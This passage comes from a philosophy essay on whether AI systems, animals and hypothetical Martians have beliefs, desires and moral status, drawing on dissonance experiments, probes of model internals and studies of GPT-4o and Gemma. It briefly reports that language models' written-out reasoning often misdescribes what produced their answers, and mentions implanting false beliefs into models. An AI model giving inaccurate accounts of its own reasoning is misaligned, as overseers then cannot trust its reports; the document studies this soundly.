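Chalmers thinks that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour more accurately than attitudes do, but that it may be too complicated for humans to follow and may miss patterns that different systems share. Attitudes leave out details that sometimes matter. Two chess agents could have the same log for a position, although one calculated the queen move and the other had memorised it. If the organisers change a rule, nobody can tell from the log which agent is about to blunder. For cases like this, Chalmers proposes also recording the mechanisms behind each attitude.

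We can partly give a system's reasons. Chalmers imagines a log that links earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce. It could record that the agent moved its queen because it modelled the move as winning. Asking the system may not work as well, since the reasoning that language models write out is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer. But a cause isn't always a reason in the fuller sense. If a person believes something on bad evidence, we can tell her that she ought to have known better. A thermostat with a bent strip has a false model but no evidence to weigh, so we don't call it careless. A system needs something more to be open to that sort of criticism, such as the ability to revise its models in the light of one another.

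Responsibility requires still more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. Generalised attitudes can help an investigator work out whether an AI system caused damage because the damage was its goal or because its model of its surroundings was false. The answer could matter a great deal to the system's builders, but it doesn't show that the system itself is to blame, any more than a thermostat is to blame for overheating a greenhouse. The same paper points out that it is hard to tell whether a language model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

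Moral status is about whether a thing can be wronged or harmed. On one theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of whoever lives it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI systems can have wellbeing on this theory even if they are not conscious. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that sentience is still required.

If having a generalised goal were enough for welfare, things would go badly for a thermostat whenever the boiler broke down. Hardly anyone will accept that, so a defender of AI welfare has to explain what a desire has that the thermostat's goal lacks. The stricter definition of a goal excludes the thermostat but includes the chess agent, and it is hard to believe that we wrong a chess program by beating it. We also cannot rely on a language model's reports about itself. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026)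 point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that developers train these models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, which provides an alternative explanation for their behaviour. A model may produce a complaint about a frustrated wish because people make such complaints. This is compatible with the model having a quasi-desire, but it is a reason not to infer that anything is going badly for it.

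Chalmers argued in 2022 that a being has moral status if and only if it has the capacity for consciousness. In his paper on thought logging, he says that few people think current AI systems have moral status, but that future systems that are conscious and fully reflective might have rights like ours, including a right to privacy that thought logging could violate.

On this view, having beliefs in the ordinary sense wouldn't be enough to make a machine matter for its own sake either. In an older paper, *Self-Ascription Without Qualia*, Chalmers imagines Zombie Dave, a physical copy of himself that has no experiences. Zombie Dave says that his car is in the driveway, and Chalmers thinks that he believes it. If both views are right, Zombie Dave has beliefs but doesn't matter for his own sake. So even if philosophers agreed that a machine believes and desires things just as we do, we would still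 need to know whether it is conscious before we could say whether it is wrong to frustrate its goals.

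## Whether the dispute is about the word "belief" or about minds

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), a paper about attributing minds to language models, quotes the remark and compares "swim" with "fly". English speakers restrict "swim" to certain ways of moving through water, but they say that aeroplanes and rockets "fly" just as birds do. This difference between the verbs doesn't matter to people who study fluid mechanics.

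The argument about the calm Martian may be similar. Both sides agree about what she does and how little she minds being wrong. If they disagree only about whether to call one of her states a belief, settling the dispute would teach them nothing more about her. They would learn only whether "believe" is more like "fly", which we apply to planes, or more like "swim", which we don't usually apply to submarines.

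### Two things called belief

Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that people already use the word "belief" for two different things. When his cats meow for food well before dinner time, he says that they believe it is dinner time. He is ascribing an *attitude of belief*, which the cats have if they fit his idea of what it is for a cat to take it to be dinner time. He isn't offering a theory of what goes on inside them. A psychologist who suggests that a stored representation of the time causes the meowing is instead proposing a *cognitive state of belief*, a working part of the cat's mind.

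The title refers to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1892 rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one explains it fairly. The Quaker gun in the title is a log made to look like a cannon. Curry reads Morgan's rule as a demand to consider other explanations before accepting the obvious one. On this reading, a psychologist should wait for evidence before she says what causes the meowing. The cats' owner doesn't have to wait in the same way, because he hasn't proposed a hidden cause. He can still be mistaken, for instance if the cats are only pacing because they have seen a fly.

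Schwitzgebel wants a theory of belief to capture a person's overall way of acting in the world and reacting to it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want it to explain how beliefs cause behaviour. Curry thinks that each theory does what its defenders want, and that the two only seem to conflict because both sides use the word "belief".

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ascribe two contradictory beliefs to the mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious of his red eyes. On an account like Schwitzgebel's, she is an in-between case, because she fits part of the pattern for believing that he smokes and part of the pattern for believing that he doesn't. If these claims are about different things, both can be true, and she has two contradictory cognitive states and one in-between attitude. Similarly, someone who knows that there are eight planets may have the attitude of believing that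 there are fewer than 127 without having stored that information. The calm Martian has the attitude of believing that it is raining, but may lack the cognitive state that human psychologists describe.

A creature could also have the cognitive state without the attitude. Someone might hold that believing it is dinner time requires being able to think about time itself. By that standard, cats that can't do this lack the attitude, but they might still have the same cognitive state that helps to produce it in humans. For Curry, attitudes and cognitive states would be distinct even if psychofunctionalists were right about every detail of the mind, because people use attitudes to make sense of one another, whereas a cognitive state is whatever has a certain function in the mind.

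He also describes a bad argument that comes from confusing them. A sceptic knows that people have beliefs in the everyday sense, and that nobody has yet established which cognitive states animals have. If she treats everyday beliefs and cognitive states as the same thing, she will conclude that nobody knows whether cats believe anything, even in the everyday sense. Someone could make the same mistake about a household robot by arguing that nobody can know what it believes until researchers have decoded its network.

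### What each side could say in reply

According to Curry, the two camps disagree most sharply about what the word "belief" is for. Schwitzgebel would reserve it for the outward pattern, because ordinary people, philosophers and social scientists mostly care about that pattern when they talk about belief. Mandelbaum would reserve it for the inner state, because that use helps scientists explain behaviour. Both are reasons for using a word a certain way, and the two camps could satisfy both by adopting a second word.

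Mandelbaum could make a stronger reply by denying that there are two subjects. When a neighbour says that the mother really believes her son smokes, he is trying to explain why she asks about her son's red eyes. A psychologist is trying to explain the same behaviour. Likewise, chemists who analysed water were studying the same liquid that people had been drinking, and they found out what it was.

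Some linguistic evidence supports this reply. In *Dispositionalism and Realism*, Bantegnie quotes an argument by Frances Egan about sentences such as "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health". "Because" seems to work here as it does when we say that a fire started because of an overloaded circuit. Krzysztof Posłajko, whose book Bantegnie discusses, accepts the argument and concludes that the everyday concept of belief is a concept of inner causes.

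Bantegnie rejects this conclusion. A dispositionalist can accept all the everyday signs of belief that Posłajko lists, such as asserting something or saying yes when asked about it. Posłajko also thinks that no real category of inner causes corresponds to belief, yet wants much of what people say about beliefs to be true. It is hard to see how any of it could be true if the everyday concept requires such causes. Egan's examples are less decisive than they look. Her sentences show that beliefs help to explain actions, but the word "because" can also introduce a disposition. A vase may break because it is fragile, although it has to fall as well, and its fragility is not a part inside it.

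Schwitzgebel could object to the other half of the settlement. It would be strange to call a stored sentence one of the mother's beliefs if it made no difference to what she said, did or felt. He could ask why an inner state should be called a belief unless it produces the right pattern of speech, action and feeling. If that pattern is what justifies calling it a belief, his account is right.

The settlement favours Schwitzgebel more than it seems to. Curry defines attitudes of belief as the beliefs that people correctly ascribe to one another in daily life, and his account of them refines Schwitzgebel's. So Schwitzgebel's side wins on the everyday question of whether the Martian believes that it is raining. Mandelbaum gets a theory of the cognitive states in human heads, which doesn't have to match ordinary judgements and was never the target of the chauvinism objection. But a defender of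 the human-centred view who wants to say that Martians lack *belief*, and not just a certain inner state, can't accept these terms.

The two subjects may still turn out to be closely connected. Bantegnie suggests two ways a pattern of dispositions could be a natural category in its own right. Psychologists might find that the dispositions regularly occur together, or neuroscientists might find that they depend on the same underlying property in every believer. The second test doesn't help decide whether Martians are believers, because neuroscientists would have to know that before they could find out what every believer has in common.

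### What remains once the notions are separated

Chalmers thinks there are several notions associated with the word "belief", not just two. He labels them belief1, belief2 and so on, and thinks disputes over which of them is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. He adds that there can still be substantive disputes about which systems have states of each sort.

One way to find out how much of the dispute is verbal is to stop using the word "belief" and see what people still disagree about. Suppose a defender of the human-centred view says the Martian has no state that makes her uneasy when evidence goes against it, and Schwitzgebel agrees. If the defender also agrees with him that she consistently acts and reasons as though it is wet outside, they have no disagreement left about her.

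In other cases, the same exercise leaves more to argue about. Schwitzgebel and an analytic functionalist might agree about everything the household robot does and computes, but still disagree about the robot itself, because they disagree about whether it experiences anything. Psychologists can also disagree about whether a single inner representation guides both what a person says and what she does, as J. Christopher Jenson required of beliefs, and deciding how to use the word "belief" won't settle that question.

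Another question is whether any category both covers humans, Martians and machines and explains something about them. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares this to the biology of vision. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of receptor cell, while some other animals, such as insects and molluscs, use a type with the opposite electrical response. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision will treat the first type as essential, while one who studies vision in all animals will treat it as only one way to detect light. Both categories of vision are real, and which one a biologist uses depends on what she wants to explain.

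This is a problem for the idea that science will discover what belief is. Psychologists might find both a category that fits only human belief and a wider one that includes the Martian's states. Each might support its own generalisations, as both categories of vision do. Chemists didn't face this problem with water, because H2O was by far the best candidate. If there are two good candidates for belief, scientists can describe both without settling which one the English word refers to.

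Chalmers's first reply to the chauvinism objection is that the word "belief" applies less chauvinistically than the objection supposes. In the same paper, he allows that "belief" and "desire" may be less natural words for AI systems than for people, because they have many connotations from the human case. These claims are compatible, since saying that an AI system believes something could sound odd and still be true. But the first claim is about the word, so he needs evidence about how people use it.

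### What people say about robots, companies and chatbots

In one experiment, people read about a character called David and said whether they agreed that he believed that 2+2=4, or that he could feel pain. David was either a human or a robot, and had either a human brain or a computer processor. About two dozen people read each version. Their willingness to say that David had the belief did not differ reliably across the four versions, but they were clearly more willing to ascribe pain to the human with a human brain than to any of the others. Of the 25 people who read about a human with a processor, 11 agreed that he could feel pain, eight disagreed and six did neither.

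The groups were small, however, so failing to find a reliable difference doesn't show that people treat all four alike. The gap in belief attribution between the ordinary human and the ordinary robot was fairly close to statistically significant, though a second experiment, which asked about an emotion instead of pain, found no sign of one. It also matters that the belief was about simple arithmetic, because some people who would say that a pocket calculator knows that 2+2=4 might hesitate to say that it believes its owner is late for work.

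People also ascribe desires to companies. Experimenters asked people to rate sentences from 1 (figuratively true) to 7 (literally true), including obvious figures of speech, such as "Einstein was an egghead", and plain statements, such as "Carpenters build houses". People tended to treat sentences like "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. A company has no brain of its own, so this seems to be good evidence that "want" isn't restricted to things with brains, although some participants may have been thinking of what the people who run the company want.

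The wording of such questions can make a large difference. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, discusses a series of experiments about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy has to put the box of a certain colour in front of the door. In 2010 Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training tended to say that Jimmy saw red but deny that he felt pain or anger. The result doesn't seem to come from careless answers. In a later study they printed the story so badly that people had to concentrate to read it, and most still said that Jimmy saw the colour.

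Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that people said "saw" only because the questionnaire gave them no other way to say that the robot, Jimmy, had processed information about the box. They let people choose as many statements as seemed right from a list, including that Jimmy "detected green" and that he "identified the green box". Only seven of 25 people then said that Jimmy saw green, but only 16 of 28 said so about Timmy, a normal student who did the same task. Hardly anyone can have doubted that Timmy saw the colour, so the list itself probably made people less likely to choose "saw".

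Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people and a blue box. This time 42% said Jimmy saw blue, and 67.5% said Timmy did. He then changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box" for another 100 people, and slightly more than half said Jimmy did. These questions were about seeing, not believing, but if such small changes can move the figure from 28% to over half, a single survey about whether machines have beliefs can't settle much.

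Surveys about language models have mostly asked about consciousness. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which people read an introduction to consciousness and then estimated the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the sample was representative of the US population, and more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. But the two thirds would include anyone who put the probability at 1%, and we wouldn't normally say that such a person thinks ChatGPT is conscious.

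In a 2025 Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious or sentient. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical about machine consciousness, and Southern Europeans more open to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a broader survey, which asked about 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People's answers depended partly on how the researchers presented the models, which is a reason for caution, because calling a program a companion doesn't change the program.

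People who say that an AI system believes something may not always mean it literally, either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes literal ascriptions, which people would stand by on reflection, from playful ones, such as a reader's remarks about what a character in a novel wants. Users of companion chatbots may not know which kind they are making.

None of these experiments tests the case that matters most to the chauvinism objection, the calm Martian, who differs from us in her psychology. The experiments compare humans with robots, or brains with processors. At best they show that people don't reserve "believe" for things with brains, which psychofunctionalists never denied. To test whether people would withhold the word from the Martian, an experimenter could tell them that contrary evidence makes every human believer uneasy, but that she never feels this unease. The experimenter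 could ask whether she believes that it is raining, then add that psychologists count the unease as part of belief and see whether anyone changes their answer. If people treat "belief" as they treat "diamond", many should defer to the experts.

We do take inner workings into account when we apply some mental words. Perhaps 4% of people report little or no mental imagery (aphantasia). Many of them do well at tasks that others perform by picturing things, such as working out what an object would look like if rotated. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have an unusual type of imagery. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses this example to argue that mental concepts differ in how much they depend on mechanism, and places belief among those that depend on it relatively little. For example, we say that a friend believes eating meat is wrong if she avoids it for years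 and campaigns against animal farming. This shows how we *tell* what she believes, but it doesn't show that her belief is only a pattern of conduct.

### How far usage can settle the matter

A natural-kind theorist may say that none of this matters, because surveying people who drank water would not have revealed that it contains hydrogen.

*Deflating Deflationism* answers this well by treating the widespread habit of ascribing mental states to language models as evidence about what our mental words mean, though other considerations could defeat that evidence. A scientist whose theory departs far from ordinary usage owes an explanation, perhaps of why people are so often mistaken. The paper applies this even to words for natural kinds. When scientists discovered that kelp isn't a plant, they corrected ordinary usage. But they didn't restrict "plant" to one of the narrower groups within the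 green plants, because that would have left out too much of what people called plants. They couldn't learn from usage what plants have in common, but they could learn roughly how wide a category to look for. Similarly, a chemist whose definition of water fitted only the water in the Thames would have defined the wrong thing.

The natural-kind theorist also relies on evidence about usage. Whether "belief" works like "water" depends on how speakers use it, including whether they would let experts correct them. If she dismisses evidence about speakers, she can't claim to know that "belief" works this way.

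The argument from "plant" is less convincing when the usage in question is about chatbots. People have been talking to chatbots like today's for only a few years, and whether they have beliefs is the point in dispute, so they are a poor starting point for working out what belief is. Ascriptions to animals have a better claim to be among the original samples. Curry quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita's view that people learned to talk about belief while living with both humans and animals, rather than learning it among humans and then guessing that it applied to animals. If Gaita is right, a category that left out cats would be too narrow, but it is harder to say the same of one that left out ChatGPT.

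Perhaps for this reason, *Deflating Deflationism* defends only ascriptions of states that we can understand in an undemanding way. One example is Fodor's idea that a belief is an inner state with a certain content and the right causal powers. The paper calls such a state an F-belief, and doesn't assume that this fully explains human belief. It claims that a language model with F-beliefs would have real mental states, though leaner than ours, and that people could properly call them beliefs if they made clear which sense they meant.

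A critic will reply that this shows only that the model has F-beliefs. The paper answers that F-belief is a genuine kind of mental state, not an arbitrary definition. Both may be right. If the kind is genuine, the model and a human share a kind of mental state, which is a fact about minds. Whether that state is really belief is then the sort of question Chalmers regards as partly verbal.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged more caution, mainly about what he called the bare-bones model, the trained network before anyone builds it into a chatbot. If someone gives it the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". But he says that person is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. The model may know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but that isn't the same as knowing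 *that twinkle twinkle little*, which doesn't make sense. For the same reason, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow a phrase about Rwanda's southern neighbour isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

The example shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but a network trained on the first might still acquire the second. As *Deflating Deflationism* points out, predicting the next word includes many different tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and a network that correctly completes sums it has never seen may have learned to add.

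A better argument, from Shanahan, is that something counts as having beliefs about the world only if it can correct them in light of evidence from the world. A bare model can't do this. He also denied beliefs to simple question-answering systems, but allowed that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that checked its claims and learned from its mistakes. Current assistants search the web, examine images and take account of what they find, so his warning applies less clearly to them than to the systems of 2022.

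This requirement isn't chauvinistic, because the Martian can look out of the window and change her mind about the rain. But Shanahan also says that talk of belief applies most naturally to humans, who understand one another because they share an evolutionary history. If he made that history a condition of having beliefs, it would exclude every Martian, but he offers it only as a reason to be careful with our words.

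In a footnote he explains that to ask whether something "really" has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. He isn't assuming that there is a deep metaphysical fact to discover. This is a better test of usage than people's first reactions. Someone who thinks that ELIZA understands her may stop saying so when she learns how simple the program is. But the people who read about David already knew whether he had a brain or a processor, and it made little difference to what they said about his belief, so Chalmers's claim passes the test to that extent. The Martian is never troubled by being wrong. A defender of the human-centred view has to expect that people who learned this would eventually stop saying that she has beliefs, much as people learned to stop calling kelp a plant, though the farmer who has just lost a bet to her may be hard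 to persuade.

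## How far animals and language models share the human pattern

People might stop saying that the Martian has beliefs if they learned that being wrong never troubles her, but that would make sense only if being wrong reliably troubles humans and affects what they go on to believe. According to Law 4 of the toy theory, it does, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account relies heavily on laws like it. Who or what such an account excludes depends on how well the laws describe humans and whether they also hold for animals and machines.

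### Does law 4 hold for humans?

Festinger and Carlsmith varied how much they paid students to lie. Later researchers mostly asked students to write in favour of something they opposed, and varied how free the students felt to refuse. On the standard theory, students who agreed to write should feel more dissonance and move further towards the view they defended than students who were instructed to, because they can't excuse what they wrote by saying they had no choice.

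Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most of them the essay had to argue for a substantial rise in tuition fees. An experimenter reminded some students that writing it was completely up to them and simply told others to begin. A control group freely wrote about other policies that a university committee might look into. The researchers recruited 4,898 people and, after exclusions, analysed the opinions of 3,822. These are the average answers:

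| Essay | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | How conflicted they felt (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| For the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| On other topics, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Writing for the policy made their opinions of it more favourable by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one student who had freely written for the policy and one who had written about something else, the first would be the more favourable roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers modelled their study on a 1983 experiment that had reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten students in each group.

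The answers about feeling conflicted bear more directly on law 4. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, as the law predicts. But among those who did so by choice, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, they should have ended up more favourable. The analysis was exploratory, and the students who hated the policy most may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. Students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which doesn't require discomfort.

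Some critics objected that even the students who were told to write felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies found even higher ratings of freedom in this condition and were still presented as support for the theory. They agree that their result doesn't refute the theory, because they tested it in only one way and didn't, for example, repeat the one-dollar lie. But most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 30 people in each group. They also worry that no result could count against the theory, because it lets people relieve dissonance in so many ways, such as deciding that the matter is trivial.

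If law 4 turned out to be false, a strict definition of belief that included it would imply that no human has ever believed anything, because no human state would play the role. A psychofunctionalist could avoid this by following Lewis and letting "belief" name whatever comes close enough to playing the role. But if humans can break law 4 and still have beliefs, so can the Martian. She could instead say, as natural-kind theorists do, that belief is real even if some of our generalisations about it are false, and replace law 4 with a better law. Then she can't yet say that the Martian lacks beliefs, because she doesn't know what the better law is.

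The replication suggests that the law is weak rather than false. But individual students differed from one another far more than the groups did, so a robot whose opinions never changed after it wrote an essay might be hard to tell apart from many humans. The psychofunctionalist can reply that the law holds of humans on average, but then whether one robot has beliefs depends on how other robots behave, which is the same odd feature that Lewis's appeal to populations had.

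### Monkeys, parrots and bees

Porot reasons in *The Lower Bounds of Belief* that if dissonance is a regular part of how humans update their beliefs, one might expect it in other species too. He cites a 2007 study of children and capuchin monkeys by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. The monkeys seemed to like sweets of several colours equally. But if a monkey had to choose between red and blue, for example, and took red, it then tended to take green when offered blue or green, as if it liked blue less after rejecting it.

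The economist Keith Chen pointed out a problem with experiments like this. The monkey may have had slight preferences all along. There are six ways to rank three colours, and red is above blue in three of them:

> red, blue, green
>
> red, green, blue
>
> green, red, blue

Green is above blue in two of these three. So if all the rankings are equally likely, a monkey that takes red over blue should take green over blue two-thirds of the time, even if its tastes never change. The album-ranking studies have a related flaw. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a new analysis of the tuition data, mentions that researchers have raised many concerns about this method. In 2010 Egan, Bloom and Santos reported a similar effect in children and monkeys that had made their first choice without seeing the options, so their tastes couldn't have guided it. That is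 better evidence, though it concerns preferences rather than beliefs.

Other researchers have found that rats value food more when they had to work harder for it. This resembles the way people talk themselves into liking something they worked hard for, but the food may just seem better by contrast with the unpleasant few minutes before it. If such findings reflect dissonance, the law isn't unique to humans, and an account of belief that includes it excludes fewer creatures than its critics think.

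Porot's other criterion is sentence-like thought. He cites work by Irene Pepperberg and colleagues on a grey parrot. In tests of this type, the experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. A bird that only avoids the empty cup will pick any of the other three, while a bird that reasons "it's in one of these two, and not in this one" will pick the empty cup's partner, the only cup certain to hold a treat. The parrot's success is evidence of inference, but it isn't clear that the inference used sentence-like thought, since a bird with a mental map could rule out one location and expect the treat at the other.

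Negation may be a better test, as it was in the card experiment. Porot also cites a study that used negation to test baboons for thoughts built from parts and reported evidence of them. He calls the evidence for bees tentative. Bumblebees can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and honeybees can learn to treat an empty display as showing fewer items than a display of one. These abilities suggest abstract representations, but they don't show that bees feel uneasy about being wrong. Bees may be among the borderline cases that Porot expects.

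### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Unlike monkeys, language models have been trained on text about dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. In control conversations, the essay was on an unrelated subject. In half of the main experiment's 900 conversations, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one type would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which essay to write. Before the ratings, they told it to ignore the essay and give its true view.

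Writing the essays had a very large effect on the model's ratings of Putin. When it had "chosen" to praise him, its ratings were 2.75 standard deviations above those of the control group, compared with 2.01 when it had praised him on instruction. Attacking him lowered the ratings, and this effect was also larger when the model had a choice. To check whether the model had simply written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality of the essays. Controlling for quality did not notably change the result.

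Lehr and colleagues think the most likely explanation is "a kind of emergent mimicry" of human characteristics, and they don't conclude that GPT-4o feels dissonance. A comparison with the tuition essays supports this explanation. Being free to refuse made no difference to thousands of students but made a clear difference to GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore fit the textbook description of people better than the students did, as one might expect if it had learned the pattern from text. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the experiments differed in topic and wording, and choice may matter to people in some settings.

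*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* reports that an essay about Putin shifts GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o wrote it. This suggests that the model is responding to any text in front of it, not to a conflict between its own conduct and its opinion. The result explains the effect of the essay better than the effect of choice. To explain the effect of choice, the paper relies on the more general point that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers dramatically. Cummins and colleagues also objected that the results were effects of the context. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only mimicry and that new data refuted the critics' evidence.

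How a language model stores information also matters here. Choices affect later preferences even in people with amnesia, so a choice must change something stored in them. An ordinary language model starts each conversation in the same state. If someone deletes the essay from the transcript, nothing of it remains to affect the ratings. Such a model also doesn't follow the law that a belief grows stronger if left alone, because its weights don't change between conversations. A system that keeps notes or continues to train might be different.

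In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3, a Google model, questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They then showed it advice from a fictional second model and let it answer again. Sometimes the transcript included Gemma's earlier answer, and sometimes "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see the earlier one, but in only 13.1% when it could. It wasn't just copying the earlier answer, because when the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one in an easy task, Gemma usually corrected the mistake.

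Sticking to a visible answer looks rather human. Gemma's response to disagreement looks less so. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. An ideal reasoner's confidence would become

> (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

That is a fall of 0.17. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 0.37. Gemma gave the adviser's opinion too much weight, whereas someone trying to relieve dissonance would probably play it down. Gemma also differs from the calm Martian, who gives evidence its proper weight.

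Models may also lack the settled view of themselves that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use to explain the one-dollar lie. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which models usually favoured options associated with their own identity. But when researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured options associated with that identity instead. A student who wanted to keep thinking well of himself presumably wouldn't transfer that preference to a different identity just because an experimenter assigned it to him.

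Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show that the same mechanism produced it. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, built simulated people using Gemma 2, an older Google model. One type looked for any inconsistency among its attitudes, beliefs and conduct, recorded that it felt discomfort, and chose a way to resolve it, as Festinger's theory says people do. Another reacted only to threats to its image of itself as moral or competent. A third had no inner conflict and worked out its attitudes from its own behaviour. All three reproduced the classic results, including those of the peg-turning experiment, while Gemma 2 alone showed no change of attitude. The researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results, so the success of all three is weak evidence about how people work, but it does show that discomfort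 isn't needed to produce the behaviour.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. A result about GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

### Signs of belief in current models

Whether models share the platitudes about belief is a separate question from whether they obey law 4. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to many different questions. For instance, they described a patient and asked the model how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet at certain odds. They used 16 such prompts for each of 500 cases. They did the same for games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf, and for predictions about social science experiments.

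If the model has a degree of belief z that the patient is ill, then z should make some answers more likely than others. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

> log-odds of answering yes = a + b × (log-odds of z),

where a and b are fixed for each type of question. When b is positive, a more confident model is more likely to say yes. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. Giving each case a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

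This is good news for anyone who thinks belief is an outward pattern, at least in these three areas. Schwitzgebel's doubts about Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerned this kind of consistency. But the experiment doesn't show what produces the pattern. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons, so two conversations with the same model may end up involving different beliefs.

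To look for beliefs inside a network, researchers need to know what would count as finding one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. If it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.
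- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it decides what to output.

None of these conditions involves dissonance or any other discovery about humans, and the calm Martian could meet all four. The accuracy condition might seem unfair to a systematically deceived creature. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonable belief might be the better standard in philosophy but prefer accuracy because researchers can test for it. That preference makes sense if the condition is a way of finding beliefs rather than part of what belief is.

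The conditions are harder to meet than they sound. One team trained probes that could classify statements such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false from a model's activity. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence doesn't solve this problem, because a probe could be detecting whether most Westerners believe a statement rather than whether it is true. Those judgments can be about as coherent as judgments about truth, and the two agree about most settled facts.

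Later work had more success. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found that models represent truth roughly as a single direction in the space of their internal activity. Li and colleagues made models more truthful by pushing their activity along such a direction, which is evidence that models use it. Slocum and colleagues trained models to accept false facts and found that the implanted beliefs could behave much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. It would also be hard to convince a person that gravity pulls upwards, so this brittleness may be a sign that a model's beliefs are coherent.

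In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein compare language models with several philosophical theories of representation. They argue that the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent (colours and directions, for example), and arose through selection, namely training. In the Othello network, probes identified the contents of squares with a 1.7% error rate. So language models do well on theories that require inner representations but not human psychology.

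They are less sure that models are disposed to act as belief and desire require. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model promoting goals. Its behaviour in games suggests that it may be, but they leave the matter open. Smolin and Wilder's experiment doesn't settle it either, since many of their prompts told the model what was at stake. Goals are also harder to find inside a network than beliefs about settled facts, because researchers can train a probe for truth on sentences they know to be true, but have no comparable list of things a model is known to want.

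### Does training by reward produce desires?

Schroeder's theory offers another way to look for desires, since developers train many models by reward in the psychologist's sense. In a common method, a model gives several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. Often a second model learns to predict people's ratings and then rates answers in their place.

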